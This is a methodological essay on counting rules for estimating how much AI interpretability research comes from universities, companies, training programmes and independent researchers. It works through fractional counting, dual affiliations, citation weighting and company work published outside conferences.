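Bibliometricians have long disagreed over whether to use full counting (called any-author counting here) or fractional counting. According to *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015), most studies that compare the two prefer fractional counting, although it can be argued that they measure different things. Gauffriau lists participation as a reason researchers give for full counting. Full counting directly gives the number of interpretability papers with any university involvement, which fractional counting does not.

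Full counting is less suitable for dividing a field among sectors, because it counts joint papers several times. *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (2012), which compares universities, gives this double counting as its main reason for preferring fractional counting.

It is less clear how much the choice matters in practice. Gauffriau and Larsen concluded in *Counting methods are decisive for rankings based on publication and citation studies* that the counting method is decisive for country rankings. The Leiden researchers, by contrast, found a correlation of 0.97 between the full and fractional versions of one citation indicator for 500 universities. But a high correlation only means that universities with high scores on one version tend to have high scores on the other. The scores themselves can still differ, and changing the counting rule can raise or lower the share credited to a whole sector,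 such as academia.

Full counting also depends on team size, as the growth in solo workshop papers showed. Suppose each author has a 60% chance of being at a university, regardless of who the co-authors are. The chance that a paper with n authors has at least one at a university is 1 − 0.4ⁿ, which is 84% for two authors and 99% for five. The chance that all n are at universities is 0.6ⁿ, which falls from 36% for two authors to 8% for five. The fractional share stays at 60% whatever the team size.

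Authors don't team up at random, so the effect is weaker in practice. Maganur and Kejriwal found fewer mixed papers than random teams of the same sizes would produce, in all the major subfields they examined. Even so, if teams grow over time, the share of papers with at least one academic author can rise without universities doing more of the work.

Full counting can distort comparisons between fields. Waltman and van Eck (2015) show in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* that it favours fields with many joint papers when those papers also attract more citations. In simple paper counts, it could similarly make interpretability appear more academic than machine learning as a whole only because more of its papers are joint. Fractional counting avoids this, but many baselines, including Bosten and Kleinberg's for NLP, count papers with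 at least one industry author. Researchers who use these baselines therefore also have to calculate the any-author share.

#### Dividing the point by author or by sector

Fractional counting can also give each sector on a paper an equal share of the credit, regardless of how many authors each sector has. Waltman and van Eck discuss a similar choice for organisations. If nine of a paper's ten authors work at one organisation and the tenth at another, an equal split gives each organisation half the credit, while a split by author gives them 90% and 10%. Waltman and van Eck think the split by author is usually closer to what each organisation contributed, though they accept that nobody can know this from the author list alone.

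Splitting credit by author also makes it easier to record narrow sectors and combine them later. Suppose someone decides to count training programmes as academic. In the four-paper example, the fractional shares of 62% and 8% add to 70%, and companies stay at 30%. The any-author shares of 100% and 25% can't be added, so they would have to recount the papers.

A less obvious problem with splitting each paper's point equally between sectors is that the result depends on how the sectors are defined. The company in Paper 4 gets a third of the point if training programmes and universities are separate sectors, but half if they are merged. Merging them would raise the company share of the whole set from 33% to 38%, even though the companies' contributions are the same.

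The main objection to fractional counting is that it treats all authors on a paper as equal contributors. Twenty of Gauffriau's 32 methods address this by dividing a paper's credit according to each author's place in the list. These methods need a scale of weights, which seems hard to choose for interpretability without asking a sample of authors what each person contributed. Gauffriau also reports the argument that fractional counting discourages collaboration, since adding a partner reduces everyone's credit. This would matter if funders started to reward universities for their academic share.

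Fractional counting by author is the best choice for a headline figure on who does interpretability research. The any-author and university-only shares should appear beside it, since they take little extra work and show how much the headline figure depends on the counting rule. Waltman and van Eck report that Moed similarly recommended using several methods together because each provides different information.

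### Does author position show who led the work?

First-author counting assumes that the first author contributed most. Waltman and van Eck point out that this makes no sense in fields where authors are usually listed alphabetically. In other fields, reasonable evidence supports the assumption.

Two studies examined the source files of papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting system that lets writers define their own shorthand commands, called macros. *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) estimated each author's contribution to 397,521 papers from the number of distinct macros. First authors contributed significantly more than everyone else, and contributions declined down the author list, except that last authors tended to contribute more than middle authors. *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) found a similar pattern in 411,808 papers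 with up to eight authors, where last authors contributed more than middle authors in large teams.

Macros are evidence of who wrote the paper, but other people may have had the idea or run the experiments. *Patterns of authors contribution in scientific manuscripts* (2016) used descriptions of what each author did and found that first authors were the most likely to have performed the experiments, and last authors were usually the least likely. The paper's conjectured explanation is that last authors generally supervise.

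First-author counting probably shows where the hands-on work happened, and last-author counting where the supervision came from, but neither reliably identifies who led. In *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai use the first author's affiliation to decide which side initiated a joint paper. Roughly 80% of the joint papers have an academic first author, so they conclude that academia leads these collaborations.

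Their data support the narrower claim that academics usually do most of the writing. A company researcher may choose the question, provide access to a model and meet the student every week, and still be listed last. This is probably common in interpretability because of training programmes such as MATS. In the invented set, counting by first author credits companies with one of the four papers, while counting by last author credits them with three.

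A simple improvement is to record the first and last authors' affiliations together. Paper 2 would then be "university first, company last", and Paper 4 "training programme first, company last". A table of these pairs would show how much university work has a company supervisor, which a single percentage would not show. The table would still rely on the convention that supervisors are listed last, so it would be worth checking a sample against the contribution statements that some papers include.

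Papers with several first authors need their own rule. *Trends in Equal-Contribution Authorship* (2026) studied biomedical papers that label some authors as equal contributors. About 38% of the labelled authors were at or very near the start of the list, far more than anywhere else in it. Machine-learning papers often carry such labels too. If a paper names a student at MIT and an engineer at Google as equal first authors, the order of their names may be arbitrary, so giving each sector half a point is fairer than crediting only the sector of the author listed first.

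### The effect of the rule in a real dataset

Strauss and colleagues compared generative AI papers from six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington) and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025.

For most of their analysis they used fractional counting. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI gets half a paper and half of its citations. They also published unadjusted totals, which credit whole papers:

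| Measure | Universities | Companies | Universities' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI papers, full | 6,899 | 2,540 | 73% |
| Generative AI papers, fractional | 3,578 | 1,527 | 70% |
| Citations of those papers, fractional | 78,858 | 119,845 | 40% |
| Safety papers, full | 795 | 383 | 67% |
| Safety papers, fractional | 438 | 255 | 63% |

Switching from full to fractional counting lowers the universities' share here by only three or four percentage points, while weighting by citations lowers it by 30 points and changes which group has the largest share.

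#### Two totals that seem to disagree

The table's fractional totals for generative AI are higher than those in an appendix to the study, which gives 3,140 papers for the universities and 1,272 for the companies. The differences, 438 and 255, are exactly the numbers of safety papers, so the appendix row labeled "All Generative AI" evidently leaves safety papers out.

Two other figures support this reading. The study gives unadjusted totals of 6,104 and 2,157 under the same label, which add up to its stated total of 9,439 papers only if the 795 and 383 safety papers are included, so the first row of the table above includes them. The study also puts safety at 12% of the universities' work, which matches 438 out of 3,578, whereas 438 out of 3,140 would be 14%.

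The mistake would barely change the academic share, since the lower totals give 71% instead of 70%. It would have a larger effect on the share of each group's research that is about safety, which for the companies would be 20% instead of 17%.

Another problem is that the full counts add up exactly to the stated totals of 9,439 papers and 1,178 safety papers. With any-author counting, the two groups' counts should add up to more than the number of different papers, because a paper by Stanford and Google belongs to both. The study may have assigned each joint paper to one group, or its totals may include some papers twice. Strauss and colleagues report finding surprisingly little co-authorship between the groups, which would keep the error small, but these are not strictly any-author counts.

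#### Why eleven institutions cannot stand for a field

The 70% depends on which institutions are compared, so it does not measure the academic share of all generative AI research. Google DeepMind, which in this study includes the rest of Google, accounts for 969 of the companies' 1,527 fractional papers. Without it, the universities' share would be 87% by papers and 61% by citations. Adding ten more universities, each with as many papers as New York University, would raise the original 70% to 83%.

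The selection also covers the two sectors unequally. Färber and Tampakis found almost 4,000 universities that had published on AI, half of them with four papers or fewer, but only about 170 companies. Google, Microsoft and Facebook wrote more than a quarter of the papers with only company authors. Five large companies can therefore account for a substantial part of company research, while a selection of six universities omits most university research. The true academic share of generative AI papers is probably well above 70%.

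The counts also leave out co-authors at other institutions. The fractional counts add up to 5,105 points for 9,439 papers, and most of the difference presumably belongs to those co-authors. The 70% is therefore the universities' share of the points credited to these eleven institutions, not of the total number of papers. In interpretability, the same method would exclude Apollo Research, EleutherAI, MATS and every independent researcher.

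The study has a category for interpretability and transparency, but its charts omit the numbers for small categories, so they do not give complete totals for that subject even for the eleven institutions.

Comparing chosen institutions is still useful for other questions, such as whether OpenAI publishes more than Stanford. Measuring a whole field requires selecting papers by topic and venue, then recording the institutions listed on them.

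### What citation weighting adds and distorts

A plain count gives every paper the same weight, while citation weighting gives more credit to work that other researchers use. In the data from Strauss and colleagues, the average university paper had 22 citations and the average company paper had 78. Differences in topic do not seem to explain this gap, because after adjusting for topic they estimated that company papers had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%.

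If the four invented papers had 10, 20, 150 and 20 citations, weighting by citations would lower the fractional academic share from 62% to 41%. Nearly all of the drop comes from Paper 3, which has three quarters of the citations and mostly company authors.

Real citation counts are at least as uneven. Färber and Tampakis examined papers from five major AI conferences:

| Authors | Papers | Mean citations | Median citations |
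|---|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 19,800 | 24 | 5 |
| Companies only | 1,200 | 80 | 5 |
| Both | 3,300 | 38 | 8 |

The typical company paper had no more citations than the typical university paper, but a few extremely highly cited papers pulled up the company mean. Universities also had highly cited papers, including one with 42,481 citations, about 6% of the sample's total. In the larger dataset, which includes journals and smaller conferences, leaving out Google, Microsoft and Facebook cuts the mean for company papers from 84 citations to 24, compared with 17 for university papers.

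Abuwala and colleagues found the same pattern in NLP, counting only the citations that papers received in their first three years. About 55% of academic papers and 57% of industry papers had at least 10 citations, but industry papers were more than twice as likely to reach 100 (6.9% versus 2.9%). A citation-weighted share therefore mostly reflects the few most-cited papers.

Counting citations instead of papers makes the result very sensitive to missing data. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their dataset lacked the citations to a well-known OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions. The paper has about 13,000 citations, and all its authors were at OpenAI. Including them would raise OpenAI's total by almost three quarters, from 17,709 to about 30,700, and lower universities' share of all citations from 40% to 37%. Leaving one paper out of a plain paper count of this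 size would have no visible effect.

Citations also take time to build up, which is a particular problem in a young field. Giving every paper the same three years to collect citations, as Abuwala and colleagues did, is fair, but it would now exclude nearly all of the AI safety papers in the tracker. Only about 9% of them date from 2023 or earlier. Counting all citations to date keeps the recent papers but gives them hardly any weight, so the result would mainly show who wrote the field's early papers.

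Citation-weighted shares also depend on who is citing. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* found that 12% of industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 2% of papers without funding. It also found that industry-funded papers disproportionately cite one another, though the effect was small. The study is about funding rather than affiliation, but if companies publish more and favour each other's papers, their citation-weighted share will rise even if researchers elsewhere use their work no more than before.

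Färber and Tampakis warn against treating citations as a measure of quality, because quality also includes traits such as originality and soundness. To limit the influence of a few famous papers, they sort papers into six classes by citation rank and score them from 1 for the bottom half to 6 for the top 1%. Joint papers have the highest average score, at 2.67, compared with 2.34 for company papers and about 1.91 for university papers, although company papers have the highest mean number of citations.

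The same scores could replace *c* in the citation-weighted formula. A paper with 40,000 citations would then count six times as much as an ordinary one, instead of thousands of times. For interpretability, it would be best to rank each paper only against others from the same year, so that papers from 2026 do not all end up in the bottom class.

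## Counting authors with more than one tie

Most counting rules assume that each author belongs to one sector, but many people who write interpretability papers have ties to two or three institutions. A professor may work part-time for a company, and a doctoral student may spend a summer at one. A fellow on a training programme may also have a university place and a mentor at a frontier developer. Independent researchers have no institution to credit.

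### Professors who also work for a company

Under fractional counting, Fazl Barez gets one author's share of the credit for *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Dividing that share between Oxford and the startup Martian requires another rule.

Suppose a set of papers has 100 authors with equal weight. Sixty work only at universities, 25 work only at companies, and 15 do both. The academic share depends on what happens to those 15:

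| Treatment of the 15 authors with both ties | Academic share |
|---|---|
| All count as company authors | 60% |
| A fifth of each goes to the university | 63% |
| Half of each goes to the university | 67.5% |
| The first institution listed gets everything, and 10 list the university first | 70% |
| All count as university authors | 75% |

Every rule gives an academic share between 60% and 75%, because the other 85 authors count the same way each time. The gap between the bounds always equals the proportion of authors with both ties. In the computer vision data from Kotseruba and colleagues, 9% of authors had both ties in 2019, so the choice of rule could change the academic share there by up to nine percentage points. Nobody appears to have published the proportion for interpretability.

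Classifying each author by the first institution listed is quick and puts every author in one sector. But the order may be arbitrary, or it may reflect where the author spends most time or which contract came first.

Strauss and colleagues give each author a single affiliation. They choose one of the six universities and five companies in their sample if the author lists one, and otherwise the first affiliation listed. Facebook (2018) named eight researchers who divided their time between its AI lab, FAIR, and a university. Six of them were at McGill, Georgia Tech, Montréal, University College London or Tel Aviv, none of which is in the sample. If they listed both posts, the rule would credit only Meta, whatever the order. The other two, Yann LeCun and Rob Fergus, were at New York University, which is in the sample along with Meta, and the published rule doesn't cover that case. The rule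 can also favour universities, since a Stanford professor who worked for Goodfire would count entirely as Stanford.

This rule is reasonable for comparing eleven chosen institutions, since it never assigns their authors to an institution outside the sample. A count of a whole field includes every institution, so the rule would have to assign authors with ties to both sectors to just one, which amounts to choosing one of the bounds.

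Pay is another possible tiebreaker. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, matched people who had published AI papers to US payroll records and assigned each person to the sector of their highest-paid job. Sternlicht (2025), in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, reports an estimate that company researchers can earn up to five times as much as professors. At that ratio, a professor who worked one day a week at a company and four at a university would earn more from the company and count as industry.

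An equal split is the best default, mainly because it needs no information beyond the first page and does not favour either sector. It is still arbitrary. LeCun, for example, spent 80% of his time at Facebook in 2018, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018). Using real working hours would not fix this, because people do different work in their two jobs. No fixed split would suit all the 2018 papers of Joelle Pineau, who worked at both McGill and Facebook. According to Yue's *I, Google* (2023), she published on reinforcement learning with industry colleagues, and on cancer treatment in mice and a smart wheelchair with only university colleagues.

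If an author lists two universities and one company, universities get two thirds of that author's credit when it is split equally by institution, but only half when it is split equally by sector. Splitting by institution is better, for the same reason as splitting a paper's credit by author. Counting university-only papers needs a separate rule, because a paper whose sole author is at both New York University and Meta could otherwise count as both university-only and company-only. For this count, an author should be treated as a university author only if every institution they list is a university.

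### Posts that the paper leaves out

The bounds cover only the ties that authors declare. If a professor has a company post but lists only the university, the paper's first page doesn't show the company tie. Hagendorff and Meding give this as a limitation of their study.

Yue's data suggest that such omissions favour universities. In Scopus, he found 3,965 AI conference authors who had listed both a university and a company on at least one paper. In the same year, some also published papers that listed only the university or, less often, only the company.

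Omitting a company tie isn't necessarily a mistake, since the company may have had nothing to do with the paper. Yue also argues that AI researchers tend to treat a company tie as a mark of prestige, which gives them a reason to declare it. His publication data end in 2017, and this may be less true of interpretability now, when some readers want to know whether a company is assessing its own models.

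If 6 of the 60 university-only authors above also had hidden company posts, the lower bound would fall from 60% to 54% and the equal split from 67.5% to 64.5%. The upper bound would stay at 75%.

Finding posts that a paper doesn't list requires other sources. The annotation guide for *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a study of large technology companies in NLP research, uses the label "DUAL" for anyone who works in academia and industry at once, even if the arrangement is unofficial. Annotators also record the person's role in each place. But the guide covers present jobs, so a dated OpenReview history is safer for older papers.

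Akcigit and colleagues warn that even their payroll records undercount academics with outside work, because consulting income is usually reported on tax forms that don't go to the state agencies that supplied the data.

### The argument over dual posts

Whether a professor who also has a company job still does academic research is partly a matter of opinion, and computer scientists argued about it publicly in 2018. Facebook was expanding its use of dual university and company jobs, and had hired at least a dozen researchers into them. Ben Recht, a Berkeley professor, attacked the model in "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", a blog post he wrote with David Forsyth and Alexei Efros. According to Axios, they argued that these dual jobs harm students and hold back research and innovation.

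Facebook argued that professors in medicine, law and business had long worked in a similar way. It said its researchers could keep teaching and advising students, who would gain access to expertise and computing power. The company also promised millions of dollars to the universities it hired from. LeCun told reporters, including GeekWire, that it took only one or two people from each university to avoid disrupting their departments. Jitendra Malik, another Berkeley professor, had joined Facebook that year and spent most of his time there. He told Axios that researchers chose their own topics and could publish results that reflected badly on the company.

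The promise about teaching did not hold for everyone. Facebook named Pineau as an example of the model, but Yue cites a 2019 profile reporting that she had stopped teaching, though she still spent half her time on university research.

Yue's results partly support both sides. He compared papers that the same person wrote in the same year with different levels of company involvement. After adjusting for differences between fields, company involvement was associated with 12% to 44% more citations, depending on the statistical model. It also moved people towards topics that companies care about, such as language processing, and away from medicine and physics. The comparison cannot rule out that researchers take their most promising ideas to the company, and citations don't show whether students suffer.

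Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, proposed that professors split their time 50–50 instead of 80–20. The critics Axios interviewed preferred companies to pay for university chairs, fellowships and grants. Such funding would raise the measured academic share even if companies had as much influence as before, because a professor in a company-funded chair lists only the university.

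It is unclear whether dual posts are becoming more or less common. Akcigit and colleagues, whose data end in 2021, found that the share of AI academics' income from second jobs began to grow around 2017, though those jobs were not necessarily at AI companies. The professors Sternlicht interviewed in 2025 disagreed about the trend. Anasse Bari of New York University thought dual posts had declined because companies now pay millions for full-time commitment, while others had seen no change.

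If Bari is right, the bounds will move closer together. If 10 of the 15 dual authors in the example left their universities, the upper bound would fall from 75% to 65% and the lower bound would stay at 60%. A study that counted every dual author as industry would show no change.

The lower bound will probably be more informative to readers who agree with Recht, and the upper bound to those who agree with Facebook. The person counting can publish both next to the equal split and avoid taking a side.

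### Doctoral students at companies

The survey by Barez and colleagues lists Belinda Li under both MIT and Anthropic, but the listing does not show whether her tie to Anthropic was a job, an internship or a fellowship. Other students list only their university as an affiliation and mention an internship in a footnote. Software that reads only the affiliation lines will miss those internships.

How interns are counted matters most on papers with few authors. For example, a paper might have three authors: an intern, their company supervisor, and a professor. Universities get two thirds of the credit if the intern counts as a student, one third if the intern counts as staff, and half if the intern's share is split evenly between the two.

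It is also reasonable to split an intern's credit between the company and the university. The company usually pays the intern and provides the computers, while the university has trained the student and may still supervise the work. A footnote saying the work was done during an internship should count as a company affiliation. Otherwise two students in the same position would be counted differently because one mentioned the company only in a footnote.

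An internship that appears only in an online profile is weaker evidence. Even if its dates match the paper's, the student may have written the paper at the university and worked on something else during the internship. Such cases belong in the error estimate.

Some students are closer to employees than to interns. In 2018 Facebook increased the number of doctoral students at its Paris lab from 15 to 40 under CIFRE, a French scheme in which a company employs a student for the length of a thesis. Recording each author's role, as the guide for *The Elephant in the Room* does, allows these students to be separated from summer interns later.

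### Fellows on training programmes

Fellowships differ in who pays and who supervises. MATS gives its fellows a stipend, while their mentors usually work for other organisations. The Anthropic Fellows Program is closer to an internship, because Anthropic funds the fellows and its own researchers do much of the mentoring. SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is part-time and remote, so participants can keep a job or stay enrolled at a university.

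A fellow may list their programme, a university, "independent" or a combination of these as their affiliation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists MATS as an affiliation for one author. Other fellows mention their programme only in the acknowledgements. The AI Safety Research Tracker credits the programme in those cases too, which helps MATS rank first there.

No count of interpretability papers appears to exist for any of the three programmes. MATS does publish a list of research from its winter 2025 round, with what appear to be the names of that round's fellows above the full list of authors. These four papers from it work with models' internals:

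| Paper | Authors | Fellows named | Fellows' part of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| *Neural Chameleons* | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| *RL-Obfuscation* | 2 | 1 | 50% |

MATS would get credit for all four papers under any-author counting, and for 1.35 of them (34%) under fractional counting if only the named fellows counted for the programme. First-author counting would leave out the paper on sparse autoencoders, because its first author, Subhash Kantamneni, who also worked on the addition study, is not the named fellow. A programme's own list of papers is therefore useful for finding fellows but is a poor measure of how much of the work they did.

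There are four plausible ways to credit a fellow. Suppose a set of papers has 200 authors, of whom 120 are at universities, 50 are at companies and 30 are fellows who list only their programme. Twelve of the fellows are doctoral students. Twenty fellows have mentors at companies and 10 at universities. Ten of the fellows attend programmes run by companies, and the other 20 attend programmes run by nonprofits.

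| Who gets the fellow's credit | University share | Company share |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation that runs the programme | 60% | 30% |
| The mentor's employer | 65% | 35% |
| The fellow's university, if any | 66% | 25% |
| A separate training sector | 60% | 25% |

Crediting the organisation that runs the programme recognises whoever selected the fellow and usually paid them. But it puts people in similar positions into different sectors. A fellow at Anthropic would count as company staff, while a MATS fellow with an Anthropic mentor would count under nonprofits.

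The best argument for crediting the mentor's employer is that the mentor often chooses the question and directs the project. But the employer may have contributed only a few hours of one person's time, and it already gets credit if the mentor is also an author. Crediting it would also make the academic share depend on which mentors each programme chooses. For the winter 2025 round, 87 prospective mentors applied to MATS and asked for 223 fellows in total, far more than the programme took, so a different selection could have moved many papers between sectors.

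Crediting the university makes sense when a doctoral student finishes the paper after returning to the lab. In other cases the university may have neither paid for the work nor known about it. Under this rule, the 18 fellows without a university also count as independent researchers, although they had a stipend and a supervisor.

A separate sector avoids these distortions and is the best choice for the main figure, but most existing baselines have no such category. A comparison with Bosten and Kleinberg, for example, would require counting the fellows in the non-industry group. Each fellow's university and mentor are therefore also worth recording, where available. Fellows who list both a university and a programme can have their credit split equally, like other authors with two ties.

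### Independent researchers

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists small research groups on its title page. Such groups can be hard to distinguish from independent work, since two people who write together can give their collaboration a name and a website. The simplest approach is to use the affiliation on the first page, so that an author who writes "independent" counts as independent and one who names a group counts in that group's sector.

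"Independent" also covers people in different positions. One may live on a grant, another may work at a bank and do interpretability in the evenings, and a third may be finishing a paper after a fellowship. None of them should count as academic merely because their paper lists no company, and the bank should get no credit for work it did not support.

Independent researchers should stay in the denominator. If 63 of 100 authors are at universities, 27 at companies and 10 independent, the academic share is 63%. Leaving out the independents raises it to 70%, even though universities did no more of the work. Solo submissions to the field's main workshop are growing quickly, so a count that drops independents could show a steady academic share even if the true share was falling.

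### What acknowledgements add

Acknowledgements often mention fellowships, grants, donated computing time and people who gave advice. Hagendorff and Meding searched the acknowledgements of the purely academic papers in their set for company names and found them in roughly 15–20% of the papers, with no clear trend between 2015 and 2019.

If papers that acknowledge a company no longer counted as purely academic, the purely academic share of their set would fall from 62% to around 50%. But the lower figure would measure something different, because thanking a Google engineer for comments doesn't make a paper partly Google's work.

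Formal declarations help much less, because only three of more than ten thousand papers contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. Bosten and Kleinberg define any academic who also has a company affiliation as having a conflict of interest, whether or not it influences the work. By that definition, nearly all such conflicts in these papers went unstated.

Funding and employment should have separate fields, because a researcher's funders and employers can be different companies. According to the profile that Yue cites, Pineau worked for Facebook while Google, Samsung and Huawei funded research at McGill. If a single field held all four companies, her university work would look like a collaboration with three companies that did not employ her.

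The wording usually shows which kind of tie it is:

| What the paper contains | How to record it | Effect on the academic share |
|---|---|---|
| A university and a company beside one author's name | Two affiliations | Split the author's credit |
| A note that an author did the work as an intern | Company affiliation, with the role "intern" | Split the author's credit |
| Thanks to a programme for a named author's fellowship | Programme tie | Only in a second, wider count |
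| Thanks to a company for employing a named author part-time | Company tie | Only in a second, wider count |
| A grant from a company or foundation | Funding | None |
| Free computing time or model access | Support in kind | None |
| Thanks for comments or discussion | Nothing | None |

The second, wider count has to apply the same standard of evidence to every sector. If it accepted an acknowledgement as proof of a MATS fellowship but required a company to appear on the first page, it would shift credit from companies to training programmes. Some papers also have no acknowledgements, perhaps because the authors ran out of space or forgot to restore them after anonymous review. So the count can reveal additional ties, but a paper with no recorded ties may still have had outside support.

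## Company research that conference counts miss

Some of companies' interpretability research never reaches a conference, so a count of conference papers misses it. Companies post some of this work on their websites and on forums, where anyone can find it and add it to a count. They share some of it late, in pieces, or without the model others would need to check the results. They keep the rest internal, and outsiders can only estimate how much there is.

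### Public work on websites and forums

Anthropic has published interpretability research on its own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, since 2021. The team explains there that this kind of research benefits from interactive articles. It would once have submitted them to the online journal Distill, but built the site because Distill had gone on hiatus.

RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the site's feed, gives dates and titles up to July 2026:

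| Year | Monthly updates | Other items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 2024 | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| 2025 | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| 2026, to 6 July | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Several of the other items are substantial studies. *Circuit Tracing*, from March 2025, describes a way to follow the steps of a model's computation on a single prompt. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, from April 2026, found representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they influence the model's outputs. It would be hard to justify leaving these out of a study of who does interpretability research because they are on a website.

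The monthly updates are harder to classify. Anthropic's team asks readers of the June 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates* (2026) to treat the results like ones a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The team expects to publish more on some of them but is "unlikely to ever write a paper" about others. The September 2025 edition of *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes the same warning. The June edition also has a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, so a scheme that counts training programs as a separate sector would not credit all of the site's content to the company.

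Google DeepMind's interpretability team, a leading group in the field, posts its informal work on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. In its first progress update, the team said that the contents "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper". In a 2025 post from the same series, collected in *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are much simpler classifiers trained on a model's activations. The results led the team to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but it did not consider them a good fit for a paper.

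*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), published at ICML 2025, also found that simple baselines matched sparse autoencoders on several tasks. Two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, belong to the Google DeepMind team, but the first page of the preprint lists MIT as the only institution. A conference count can therefore miss company work even when the conference has accepted it.

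Goodfire's research page lists 34 items dated between January 2025 and June 2026. Two of them are the paper *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* and its summary. Another describes a deployment at the Japanese company Rakuten. Several are "link posts", which point to work hosted elsewhere, including *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Only one of that paper's 29 authors is from Goodfire, so counting everything on the page as Goodfire's research would give the company too much credit.

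OpenAI also publishes research on its website. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. These totals cover different periods and all subjects, with no separate count for interpretability. According to the analysis, a blog post on a company's front page is not equivalent to an entry in an index of papers. OpenAI also seems to have a higher bar for blog posts than Anthropic.

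The 2025 and 2026 examples vary in how close they came to formal publication:

| Work | Date | Where the company posted it | Formal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Circuit Tracing* | March 2025 | Anthropic's site | None recorded in the feed |
| *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* | April 2026 | Anthropic's site | None recorded in the feed |
| Negative results on sparse autoencoders | 2025 | Forum | None planned, but a related study appeared at ICML 2025 |
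| *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* | Late 2025 | Forum | None mentioned |
| *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* | May 2026 | Goodfire's site | None recorded on the list |
| *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* | January 2025 | Link on Goodfire's site | Journal article, 2025 |

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move away from complete reverse engineering towards problems it can test on current models. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) called it one of a pair of blog posts. The post is influential but reads more like a strategy document than a study, so a count of research papers should probably leave it out.

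Neither Anthropic's feed nor Goodfire's list records conference acceptances, so a conference may still have accepted work marked "none recorded". Someone has to look up each title on OpenReview and merge any duplicate versions. For the rest, a workable rule is to include items that have named authors, a method and a result, and to group short updates separately.

The same rule has to apply to every sector, because university groups, MATS fellows and independent researchers also post results on forums and personal websites. Adding posts only from companies would artificially lower the academic share.

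### The survey that found 19 papers

In 2024, Delaney and colleagues tried to count company research directly. A reply from one of the companies shows how much such a count can miss.

To be among their 80 safety papers, 19 of them on mechanistic interpretability, a paper had to meet three conditions:

1. Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI had published it on its website, or the first author listed one of them as an affiliation.
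2. It dated from January 2022 to July 2024.
3. It was relevant to developing AI safely, judging by the title and abstract, or by the rest of the paper if these left doubt.

The researchers went through the three companies' websites by hand and ran an automated search of arXiv for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They put each paper in a single category, even if several fitted. Under these rules, a university student's paper with a Google DeepMind supervisor counted only if Google DeepMind put it on its website.

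Arthur Conmy, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, commented on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post that shared the survey. He estimated that the data missed about half of his company's mechanistic interpretability output. He named three papers: *The Hydra Effect* and two on improved kinds of sparse autoencoders. He added two more that would qualify under a wide definition, on the grounds that the survey had defined another category very widely. He also named two forum posts that he considered comparable to the Anthropic updates the survey had included.

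Oscar Delaney answered that neither search had found most of the papers, because their titles lacked the keywords and the company's website did not link to them. He accepted this as a limitation but declined to add the papers, since correcting only one company's list would be inconsistent. As for the posts, he and his co-authors had included Anthropic's updates because Anthropic called them papers on its website, and they preferred to let each company decide what counted as a paper.

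That decision may have made a large difference. Anthropic's feed contains eight monthly updates from the survey period, while Google DeepMind's similar posts were not counted. According to the survey's text, Anthropic wrote 12 of 17 papers on mechanistic interpretability. The total of 17 apparently comes from an earlier version, which missed some papers because of faulty code. If all 17 are among the final 19, Anthropic wrote between 63% and 74% of them. Adding Conmy's seven items would raise the total to 26 and lower Anthropic's share to between 46% and 54%.

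Conmy checked only the company he knew, so the survey may also have missed work from the other two. The 19 papers are best read as a minimum count for the three companies, covering a period that ended more than two years ago.

The survey did not count work from outside the top companies, so it could not show what share of safety research they produce. One commenter in the same discussion nevertheless took it as strong evidence that most safety research comes from elsewhere, because its total was tiny compared with everything on arXiv. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, thought outside research was competitive with the companies' work but did not think counting papers was a good way to compare them. Stein-Perlman also called paper counts crude, because they ignore quality and sometimes miss valuable work that is not a paper.

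### Anthropic's absence from OpenAlex

Databases can miss a company's research even when the company publishes it. When Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex for generative AI research, they found no papers from Anthropic. They explain that OpenAlex omits papers on company websites but includes most of arXiv. Since they searched by institution, some of Anthropic's arXiv papers may have been in the database but not attributed to the company.

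To fill the gap, they collected research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites and added the records Delaney and colleagues had gathered for those two companies. Then they removed entries with duplicate titles. They included research blog posts but left out product promotions, system cards (documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks) and posts that only repeated a paper.

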